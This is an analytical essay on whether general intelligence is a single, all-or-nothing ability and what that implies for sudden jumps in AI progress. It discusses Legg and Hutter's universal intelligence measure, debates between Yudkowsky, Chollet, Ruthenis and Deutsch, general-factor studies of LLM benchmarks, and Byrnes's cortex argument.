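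Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that applies to any possible machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed definitions by psychologists and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent here is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
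- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of chess or a series of coin tosses to predict.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
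- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher because it does at least a little better than chance at almost everything.

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and chess. On one reference computer, the guessing game takes 2 bits to describe and chess takes 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A second reference computer has chess built in, and the lengths are the other way round. (Real descriptions would be much longer.)

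| Agent | Reward in guessing game | Reward in chess | Score on first computer | Score on second computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.206 | 0.075 |
| Chess program | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

The learner is almost four times as intelligent as the chess program by the first measure, and less than a third as intelligent by the second. The weights also determine how much a given improvement raises the score. If the learner's designers taught it perfect chess, its score would rise by 12% on the first measure, from 0.206 to 0.231, but would more than triple on the second, from 0.075 to 0.275.

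Legg and Hutter note that changing the reference computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable computers. But ten bits are enough to change a weight a thousandfold. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, under some choices of weights, an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any agent could. It also constructs weights under which every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so no agent could move gradually from the bottom of the scale to the top. Almost all the weight is on one environment, where the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to none. Leike and Hutter regard such weights as unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones.

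The formula also gives little weight to difficult tasks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. An AI that suddenly learned to do advanced science might therefore gain almost no universal intelligence.

Despite these objections, a better choice of weights might produce a useful scale, but even a perfect scale would measure only how well an agent performs. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, whatever these are, so a bundle of thousands of special-purpose programs could get a high score. The formula shows that one number can summarise general intelligence, but not that one thing inside the agent produces it.

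### No free lunch

Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible in principle. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, then even after a thousand heads the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads, and every method of prediction is right half the time on average. Any method that does better on some sequences must do worse on others.

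This depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely, which isn't true of our world. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. After a thousand heads and no tails, the probability is 1,001/1,002. The rule's estimate approaches the true bias of any coin, and if the coin is fair, the rule soon predicts almost as well as someone who knew it was fair from the start.

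Yudkowsky ranks several predictors by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule works for a coin with any bias, but if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, it only learns that a third of them are heads. A person would notice the pattern and predict each toss. He ranks Solomonoff induction above people. It is an ideal method that could learn any pattern a short program can generate, though no real computer could carry it out. It favours simple patterns in much the same way as Legg and Hutter's formula favours simple environments.

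The no-free-lunch theorems therefore don't prevent one system from being more general than another in our world. But Yudkowsky's ranking is informal, as he acknowledges, and the predictors in it are very far apart. It doesn't measure the distance between Laplace's rule and a person, and it gives no reason to think an AI would get from one to the other in a single step.

### Does intelligence belong to a mind or to a civilisation?

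Yudkowsky was replying to a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but most of his essay rests on more concrete claims. He thinks human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. It depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and these have to develop together. He argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human contact don't develop human intelligence. He compares improving only an AI's "brain" to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. If Chollet is right, AI should improve along with the civilisation around it, and no single machine should race ahead.

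Yudkowsky agrees that people are not absolutely general, but points out that they can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. A human brain might be bad at controlling eight arms directly, but he would expect people to learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console. He responds to the example of children who grow up alone by arguing that evolution lets brains depend on anything that is always present. The visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop properly, but if many of our ancestors had grown up in the dark, it could probably have evolved to develop without it. So human brains' need for a culture is weak evidence that all intelligent systems need one.

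Chollet also argued that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have solved problems that seemed unsolvable and taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that geniuses have nearly the same brains as everyone else. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and each was present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to favour the ability much. Complex machinery therefore has to be almost universal in a species before it can work reliably, and the differences between individuals are fairly small. This is a good reply to Chollet, but it also weakens the case from g, because if we can learn little from human differences about how intelligent a machine could be, we can also learn little from them about whether its abilities would rise together.

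Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and even a very talented person couldn't reinvent it alone. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and far surpassed that knowledge after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific research. One reason for doubt is that a computer can simulate a game of Go perfectly, play it very quickly and always tell who won, while an AI testing a drug may have to wait for a trial. Such waits slow learning down, but they don't show that AI would need as long as people do. Yudkowsky is right that needing some experience doesn't imply needing a lot.

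LLMs, which became prominent after this exchange, partly support both views. They learned mostly from what people have written, so they owe much of their ability to human culture, as Chollet's view suggests. But in months of training they absorbed more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Yudkowsky's reply shows that Chollet's arguments don't rule out rapid progress in a single system. It gives little reason to expect a discontinuity, though Yudkowsky didn't intend it as the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

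### Many modules and many tasks

Some psychologists think even a single human mind contains little general intelligence. On this view, called massive modularity, the mind is a collection of special-purpose devices that evolved to solve particular problems. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared it to a Swiss army knife. They pointed out that many people fail an abstract logic puzzle but solve one with the same structure when it is about catching somebody who has broken a social rule. If minds have to be built this way, AI developers would need to build the devices one at a time.

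Massive modularity doesn't easily explain how people fly aeroplanes and prove theorems, since evolution can't have provided a device for either. Perhaps the devices can combine in new ways, or perhaps people also have something more general. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to popularise the idea of mental modules, thought that perception and language were modular but reasoning was not. Even if massive modularity is true of people, engineers don't have to copy it. The same basic training method has taught LLMs to translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry.

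The researcher Ben Garfinkel has made a related argument, that science and engineering consist of many different tasks. Even programming takes a variety of skills, and improving an AI system takes much more than programming. An AI could therefore become brilliant at one of these tasks without speeding up the whole process very much. Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) also treats the sudden emergence of AGI and a later intelligence explosion as separate hypotheses, much as MTAIR does.

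Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that each take a person a day, and each year AI becomes able to do one more of them instantly. After one year the project takes nine days, so research is only 11% faster. It is twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. This is the same kind of smooth acceleration as in the first section's table. Garfinkel's point is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform research without warning, but progress could still be very fast towards the end.

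### From one quantity to a jump

Even if all ten tasks depended on a single ability, AI could still learn them one at a time. Suppose this ability rises steadily by 10 points a year, and the tasks require 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 points. AI would then learn one task a year, just as if each needed a separate skill. It would learn them all together only if the ability jumped or the tasks all required about the same level. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) lists as an advantage of Legg and Hutter's measure that it is continuous and can register gradual progress, unlike a pass-or-fail test.

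Showing that intelligence is many separate skills wouldn't rule out a sudden jump either. Ten unrelated skills could all improve suddenly if someone found a training method that worked for all of them, or if a company spent ten times as much on training. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a partial example. When LLMs were first becoming successful, training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text was enough for them to beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

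Whether intelligence is one ability or many doesn't determine whether AI progress will jump, but it does affect how broad a jump would be. If there is a single underlying ability and something makes it jump, an AI would improve at nearly everything that depends on it. Proponents of a discontinuity still have to explain why that ability would jump.

### Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

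Researchers can now look for a general factor in AI by treating models like people taking a set of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. That is more than g accounts for in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of LLMs in which the figure was 66%. Model size explained only a quarter of the variation in this general factor. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks in different categories have a median correlation of 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

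Part of this agreement arises because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren for a similar reason: both increase with age. Krakauer tried to correct for this using 19 models and five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor captured 90% of the variation before he removed the effect of release dates and 77% afterwards. A strong general factor remains, but it could come from differences in budget. A company with more computing power and better researchers can improve its models at everything, whether or not the skills have anything in common.

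Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, one factor captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones, which include models trained to reason at length. However, the last figure comes from only four models. He also subtracted the general factor from the scores on all five benchmarks, and the remaining correlations were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. This average is weak evidence of specialisation, because subtracting a factor to which five tests contribute about equally forces the average to be close to −0.25. The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative, because models that were good at competition mathematics still tended to be good at advanced science, and those that were good at simpler mathematics tended to be good at programming.

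The result also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three factors in LLMs (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own strong factor partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. In Epoch AI's larger collection of benchmarks, the main factor explains only about half the variation. Models score high on a weaker second factor if they are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this factor "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it.

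AI's abilities look more uneven when compared with people's. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the reverse. In the summer of 2026, the best models outscored specialists on such science questions but trailed human experts on the puzzles, though newer models have narrowed this gap. So a scale that ranks AI models well may have no single point that corresponds to the human level. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating AI's intelligence as a single linear quantity. It argues that a highly intelligent system may fail at tasks that seem obvious to us, and that an excellent IQ test result doesn't show broad abilities.

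Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, though training on such data might also improve other skills.

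One way to tell the deep world from the contingent world would be to test models on something very unlike their training data and see whether the general factor still predicted their scores. Outsiders would find this hard because they don't know what the models were trained on. The result would matter for forecasts of a jump because, in the deep world, one discovery could improve an AI at everything. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, so a broad jump would require a sudden increase in spending or a new method that made many unrelated skills cheaper to teach.

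## Is generality all-or-nothing?

Even if a single ability underlies most of what an AI can do, that ability could grow in small steps. Some people think general intelligence can't grow this way, because a system either has it or lacks it. They argue from an analogy with computers, some of which have an all-or-nothing property called universality. A universal system can compute or model anything in a certain class, given enough time and memory.

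### Universal computers

Suppose a machine reads a string of a's and b's once, from left to right, and has to decide whether the string has as many a's as b's. The machine has five possible internal states, and its current state is its only memory. There are six strings of zero to five a's, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If those are two a's and five a's, the machine will give the same answer when two b's follow either one, though aabb is balanced and aaaaabb isn't. A machine with more states has the same problem with longer strings.

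A machine with one counter that has no upper limit can check for equal numbers of a's and b's. It adds one for each a, subtracts one for each b, and checks for zero at the end. Checking for equal numbers of a's, b's and c's takes two counters, and a machine with two counters can compute anything that any computer can. Computer scientists call such a machine Turing-complete. The standard example is Turing's own design, which reads, writes and erases symbols on an endless tape. Every Turing-complete machine can simulate every other, so adding a third counter or a second tape wouldn't let a machine compute anything new.

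A Turing-complete machine can still be uselessly slow. The two-counter machine can store three numbers, x, y and z, by keeping 2^x × 3^y × 5^z in one counter and using the other for calculations. If all three numbers are 10, the first counter holds about 590 trillion. To add 1 to x, the machine has to double that number by counting, and at a billion steps a second, just counting down from 590 trillion takes nearly a week.

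### From computers to minds

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, applies the idea to minds. Ruthenis writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, and his argument has four steps:

1. Some abilities are all-or-nothing, as Turing completeness is. There may also be only one way to have some of them. For example, he thinks anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty has to follow the rules of probability.
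2. Human thought is universal. People can model any mathematical object, and they cope with complicated ones by treating many parts as one thing, so that a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can in principle understand all of it, using pen and paper when their working memory runs out.
3. An agent in an open-ended world needs this universality. The world is too big to fit in its mind, so it has to work with summaries, and the things in them follow new rules. A ball doesn't behave like the particles that make it up. The agent can't know what sort of rules it will meet next, so it has to be able to model anything.
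4. Any system is therefore either general in the way people are or qualitatively less capable, with nothing in between.

Some abilities are clearly all-or-nothing, but it is less clear that human thought is universal. Ruthenis points out that nobody has found anything people can't model. If all minds were specialised, he would expect octopuses to succeed by methods we could never make sense of. The commenter cfoster0, who wrote the most detailed reply to the post, thinks animals and most of nature did baffle people at first. People came to understand them over many generations by pooling observations and building better instruments. The record of human understanding is equally consistent with a threshold and with slow accumulation.

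The claim that agents need universality looks too strong. Rats and crows get by in a world far larger than their minds without being able to model everything in it. Only an agent that had to do well in every possible environment would need to be universal. An AI could transform the economy by doing well in a great many environments. Ruthenis disagrees, because he thinks a system below the threshold can't do truly original research and so can't transform much.

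### Deutsch's version

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, draws a similar distinction but makes a very different forecast. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. He says chess programs improved because programmers increasingly narrowed the programs' search to moves likely to lead to checkmate, whereas an AGI could lose interest in winning or invent a new game. In his view, making AI better at set tasks brings it no closer to thinking. *Knowledge Creation and AI*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". If that is right, no trend in benchmark scores could show that AGI was approaching, and its arrival would break the trend.

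Deutsch also expects no further threshold above people, because of universality. Any universal computer can emulate any other, so he concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can remove those limits. Ruthenis agrees that people are universal but expects an AGI with more resources to outclass them. Universality can't settle their disagreement, because one universal computer can be a billion times as fast as another.

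People differ a great deal. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast reminded Deutsch that between 21% and 24% of Americans were in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, which includes people who can't total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Either they couldn't even in principle, in which case not everyone is universal, or universality is compatible with enormous differences in what minds achieve.

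Deutsch's account of prehistory also gives little reason to expect a visible jump. He thinks our ancestors were already creating knowledge by thinking before modern humans appeared, but that hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis followed, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas. On his account, this kind of thinking has begun only once, as far as anyone knows, and no burst of innovation came with it.

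### The mechanism first, the ability later

Ruthenis also allows for a delay between the moment when the core of general intelligence first forms in a system and the moment when the system's abilities leap. At first, the core might have little computing power, and the system might rarely use it or let old habits override it. The system might also be unskilled at directing its own reasoning. It would already be an AGI, but nearly everything it did would still come from its older, specialised parts.

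The length of the delay determines whether anyone sees a jump. Suppose the new core controls 1% of what an AI does, and its share doubles every month. It controls 64% after six months, so the developers have half a year to notice the change. If the share doubles every hour of a training run, the same change takes six hours, and the developers may not test the model until after the change has happened.

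Ruthenis expects the delay to be short. Today's models already have vast knowledge and computing power, and a general core that formed inside one of them could use both immediately, perhaps within a few steps of a single training run. His forecast of a discontinuity therefore depends on these resources as much as on the all-or-nothing property. An equally all-or-nothing core that formed in a small system with little knowledge might take years to make much difference.

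### How high is the threshold?

The threshold for Turing completeness is very low. cfoster0 mentions Rule 110, a Turing-complete system made of a row of black and white cells, each of which changes according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If minds have a similarly low threshold for generality, AI may have crossed it by about 1995 with recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Later progress would have come from larger memories, better algorithms and more knowledge, none of which has a single threshold. Getting useful thought out of a universal mind could also take a great deal of work, just as it is hard to find a row of cells that does anything useful under Rule 110.

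Ruthenis replies that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that can use any new concept the system forms, which is more than Turing completeness. He imagines a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules, and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. The person could work out from the rules alone that the centre square is a good choice. An animal, he thinks, has to eat an unfamiliar fruit to learn whether it is good. He says the algorithm is useful only to a system with a rich model of the world, so small early networks would not have learned it. He also argues that if a simple version had worked in 1995, programmers would have discovered it by hand and would now be using it for everything.

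This makes his position more plausible but weakens the analogy. Mathematicians can prove that Turing completeness is all-or-nothing, but nobody has proved this about Ruthenis's planning algorithm. He says the algorithm inherits this property from Turing completeness, which it requires. But something can have an all-or-nothing prerequisite and still come in degrees. For example, a person has to be alive to be healthy, but some living people are healthier than others.

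cfoster0 also doubts that the algorithm is a separate ingredient. Programmers have combined universal computers with planning methods for decades. The extreme case is AIXI, an ideal agent that plans using every model a computer could run. Practical approximations to it have improved results much less than other changes have. cfoster0 thinks other animals plan with abstract concepts too, and that people do it better because language lets them accumulate concepts. Ruthenis thinks people couldn't have language and culture without the all-or-nothing property, so he doesn't regard this as a rival explanation.

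Another commenter accepted that universality is all-or-nothing but expected no jump when AI reached it, because the learned rules an AI relies on could become steadily more complex and general until the whole system counted as universal. The string-checking machine, for example, can handle short strings if its counter stops at 10, longer ones if it stops at 100, and still longer ones if it stops at 1,000. Only an unlimited counter can handle all strings, but someone whose strings never exceed 1,000 letters gains nothing from removing the limit. Every real brain and computer has limited memory, so strictly speaking none of them is universal.

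Ruthenis answered that crossing the threshold would start a new feedback loop. A system below the threshold needs experiments or further training to improve its methods, while a system above it can build new concepts out of its own earlier ones. The commenter agreed that such a loop could start, but said that AI already helps to improve AI in other ways and that it wasn't clear why this loop would be much stronger. Ruthenis suggested that existing data may already be enough to work out many undiscovered laws and technologies, so a powerful mind could find them by thought alone, much faster than by experiment. His example was AI that predicts how proteins fold. This is a reason to expect speed, but the protein-folding systems are narrow by his own account, so they are evidence both that existing data contain undiscovered knowledge and that a system without universality can extract some of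 it.

### Language models as a test

In 2023, Ruthenis used LLMs as a case study and concluded that they had a lot of crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skills) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out unfamiliar problems). He put the chance that GPT-4 had any fluid intelligence at less than 2%. If a prompt sets the nonsense word "vulpnftj" to −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, an LLM still answers 2, though it has probably never seen the word used as a variable. Ruthenis explained this by supposing that the model contains a tree of stored problem-solving routines. A low-level routine has blanks for names and values, a higher one has blanks for kinds of equation, and near the top are routines for doing mathematics or philosophy. On his account, the model selects routines and fills in their blanks, but only training can give it new routines.

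As evidence, he noted that LLMs had made no scientific breakthroughs. He conceded that enough routines would eventually add up to full generality, but thought this route would be ruinously expensive. One commenter disagreed, predicting that a good test would show modest fluid intelligence in the LLMs of the time, and that their fluid intelligence would then increase more or less continuously.

Ruthenis still held this view two years later, in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He described LLMs' abilities as scattered points, each surrounded by a small neighbourhood of similar problems. He predicted that reports of AI models innovating on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He also doubted that longer chains of reasoning would solve mathematics, but said that if they did, his other predictions might be invalid. That September, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make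 Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he said he was surer than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI. He still gave about a 20% chance to outcomes in which LLMs transformed the world or destroyed humanity.

The mathematical results of 2026 came after these statements. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the amateur mathematician Liam Price solved one of Paul Erdős's problems by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement.

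The same month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes this result as different in kind from earlier AI discoveries, because people had tried and failed to settle the question and OpenAI had not built the model to answer it. In August, as Willison reports, an internal OpenAI model solved ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. Each solution cost less than $2,000, and OpenAI published the proofs in a form that a computer can check.

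Ruthenis's prediction about misleading reports has therefore failed, at least in mathematics. His claim about how LLMs work is harder to judge. Castelvecchi reported in May 2026 that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature (*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). An August essay, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), sorts the results so far into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. Both kinds of result could come from recombining what a model has already learned, although human mathematicians also make many of their discoveries by applying known techniques in new ways.

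Even specialists can find it hard to tell whether a proof contains a new idea. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses one of the August proofs, which is in his own field. He asks whether some wider theory would have made its calculations the obvious thing to do, and what else its techniques could prove, and says he has no idea.

It is now hard to argue that LLMs have no fluid intelligence at all. Writing a long proof usually requires establishing intermediate results and then building on them, which is close to what Ruthenis said LLMs couldn't do. One could still argue that they form new concepts rarely or inefficiently, but his argument depends on their being unable to form them at all.

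The results are a problem for his view. Either LLMs lack general intelligence and can still do original research, which he said such systems couldn't do, or AI has already become general without an unmistakable leap. He could reply that LLMs are only weakly general and that the leap is still to come. His distinction between mechanism and ability allows for this, but it also means that past performance can provide very little evidence against his forecast.

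### Could anyone tell from outside?

Ruthenis himself warned that weak generality would be very hard to detect from a system's behaviour. The answer is clear for a system that produces only gibberish (not an AGI) or one that has taken over the world (an AGI), but LLMs are somewhere in between. An LLM may be able to play a newly invented game only because the game resembles others in its training data. Inventing a new field of science would be convincing, but he thinks only a strongly superintelligent AI could do that on demand, and by then it would be too late to test it.

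A researcher could instead train an AI on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it made later discoveries. Ruthenis sees a problem with this too. If a discovery came soon after that date, the AI may only have to connect two known ideas from distant fields, where no single person happened to know both. If it came much later, most people would fail the test as well. He suggests choosing an obscure branch of mathematics and leading the AI through decades of discoveries in small steps. Each step would be easy, but the AI could reach the end only by reusing concepts it had formed along the way.

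Mathematicians have built a simpler test called First Proof, which Anthropic (2026) describes as ten research-level problems whose solutions were known to their proposers but deliberately withheld from AI. OpenAI reported solving six. Because the solutions were withheld, the model is unlikely to have memorised them, but it could still have combined known methods, so a sceptic like Ruthenis need not accept the result as evidence of generality.

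Deutsch is more pessimistic about testing. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* summarises his view that no behavioural test for AGI exists, because an observer can't tell how much of a program's knowledge its makers put in and how much it created. The same doubt could apply to people, who also learn most of what they know from others. When a commenter asked Ruthenis how he knew that people are generally intelligent, he cited introspection, the theoretical argument and the lack of anything people have failed to model. The commenter would instead cite the fact that people do science, and thought a similar test should work for AI. There is some reason to demand more of an LLM, since it was trained on far more text than any scientist has read and has more to recombine. But that is a reason to set harder tests, and a sceptic who wants to make a forecast should say in advance which tests would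 be hard enough.

The alternative is to look inside the system. Ruthenis hopes that with better tools for studying neural networks, developers could detect the general core as it forms and stop training while the AI was still weak. He describes the core variously as a generator of rules of thumb, a way of querying a model of the world, and the ability to stay aimed at a goal. Researchers would first have to turn one of these descriptions into something they could measure in a network.

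## Is there a simple core of intelligence still to be found?

Ruthenis's general core is all-or-nothing, but an algorithm that comes in better and worse versions could also cause a jump. It would have to be simple enough for researchers to discover in a few steps, and valuable enough that each step was a large advance. Many people who expect a discontinuity think general intelligence has a simple core like this, and that researchers haven't yet discovered at least one important part of it.

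AI Impacts lists several reasons for suspecting that intelligence is simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly. The mental moves needed to play Go might be enough for a great deal of other intellectual work, if combined with some way of working across many subjects. Deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that produced LLMs, might already be the simple algorithm and just need more hardware and some adjustment. This last possibility gives less reason to expect a jump, because hardware usually improves gradually.

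### Insight or content

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether intelligence has a simple core in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could turn a feeble AI into a formidable one, so a small team that had them could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought ability came mostly from content, meaning a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills that each help a little. He thought no small team could gather all of that alone, and he expected teams that shared content to beat teams that didn't.

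Hanson admired Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat's earlier programs had discovered interesting concepts for a while and then stopped finding them, and he concluded that the programs contained too little knowledge. Yudkowsky thought entering facts by hand missed the point. He had earlier compared it to building a calculator without understanding addition, by storing one sum after another. A table for adding any two numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries. Someone who knows how to carry digits needs only the hundred sums of single digits to add numbers of any length.

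Addition is a favourable example for Yudkowsky, because anyone who knows the rule doesn't need the table. An AI with a simple learning algorithm would still have to learn chemistry and a lot of other content, and whether progress jumped would depend on how quickly it could learn it. LLMs don't fit either man's position neatly, because the code that trains them is fairly short, but they needed a vast amount of text and computing power to acquire their content.

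Hanson later argued from citations that AI research depends on giant discoveries no more than other sciences do. A few scientific papers receive a great many citations and most receive hardly any, and this spread looks much the same across fields when each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. The argument assumes that citations roughly track the size of advances, but the number of later papers that mention an idea may have little to do with how much it improves an AI. The citation data is decent evidence against the idea that AI research in general proceeds by leaps, but much weaker evidence about one exceptional discovery that nobody has made yet.

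### The cortex as an existence proof

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case for an undiscovered core. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, thinks LLMs lack the core of intelligence and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. His evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with random settings and learns everything from vision to running a company. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but no simulation based on them does anything impressive.

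The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects experiments that support it. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed feature detectors like those in visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people have learned to find their way by echoes, and brain scans show they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

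The rival view is Cosmides and Tooby's massive modularity, the idea that most mental machinery is innate. There is evidence for this too, since anatomists find the same specialised areas in the same places in almost everyone. But a uniform cortex could also develop this way, because the nerves from the eyes and ears normally arrive at the same places in each person.

These experiments show that one kind of tissue can learn to handle several senses, but not that the same tissue is enough for science or engineering. All mammals have a cortex, yet only humans do either. If the cortical algorithm is the core of intelligence, an animal can have the core and still be far from generally intelligent. The difference in humans might come from a larger cortex, language or some other change in the brain. A larger cortex is the explanation that would best support Byrnes's view, since engineers could copy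 the algorithm and then run a bigger version.

### How short is the recipe?

For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, Byrnes has a fallback argument that the brain's algorithm, whatever it is, has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because there are four possibilities, for a total of 750 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and recording even one byte about each would take 100 terabytes, over 130,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't list the connections, so it must contain rules for growing a brain that learns the rest. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* explains that a genome could specify every connection in a brain of about a thousand neurons, but that larger brains have to repeat the same modules many times.

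This limit is real but very loose. At 44 characters a line, 750 megabytes of computer code would come to about 17 million lines, which is far from simple. Most of the genome has other functions or no known function, but if even 1% of it described how the brain learns, that would still equal 170,000 lines. The limit is therefore consistent with an algorithm that rests on five insights or on five thousand.

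A short recipe can also be very hard to find. A random password of 20 lower-case letters fits on a scrap of paper, but a computer making a billion guesses a second would need hundreds of billions of years to try them all. Researchers don't search blindly, and they can examine brains for clues. But the size of the genome doesn't indicate how many steps they still have to take, or how much each would improve an AI.

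Byrnes's other argument is that one brain design can do every human job. About 8 billion people share that design, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to it, though their ancestors needed none of these on the African savannah. He says many economists expect people to do the research and development needed to adapt AI to a new use, such as industrial design, while researchers who think LLMs will lead to AGI expect AIs to do this work eventually. Byrnes expects nobody to do it, because an AGI could learn the job as a person does, just as someone can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice.

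People also need schools, textbooks and years of training. An AI that designed and took its own training course would be doing something similar, so the second and third expectations may differ less than Byrnes thinks. The example is still good evidence that one algorithm can support a very wide range of skills, but it is weaker evidence that such an algorithm would arrive suddenly.

### From first promise to superintelligence

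In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects superintelligence to need only another 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new kind of AI does anything that looks impressive and points towards AGI. He puts the time between these two points at two years or less, and at the low end, a single training run might pass both. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates its own development, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

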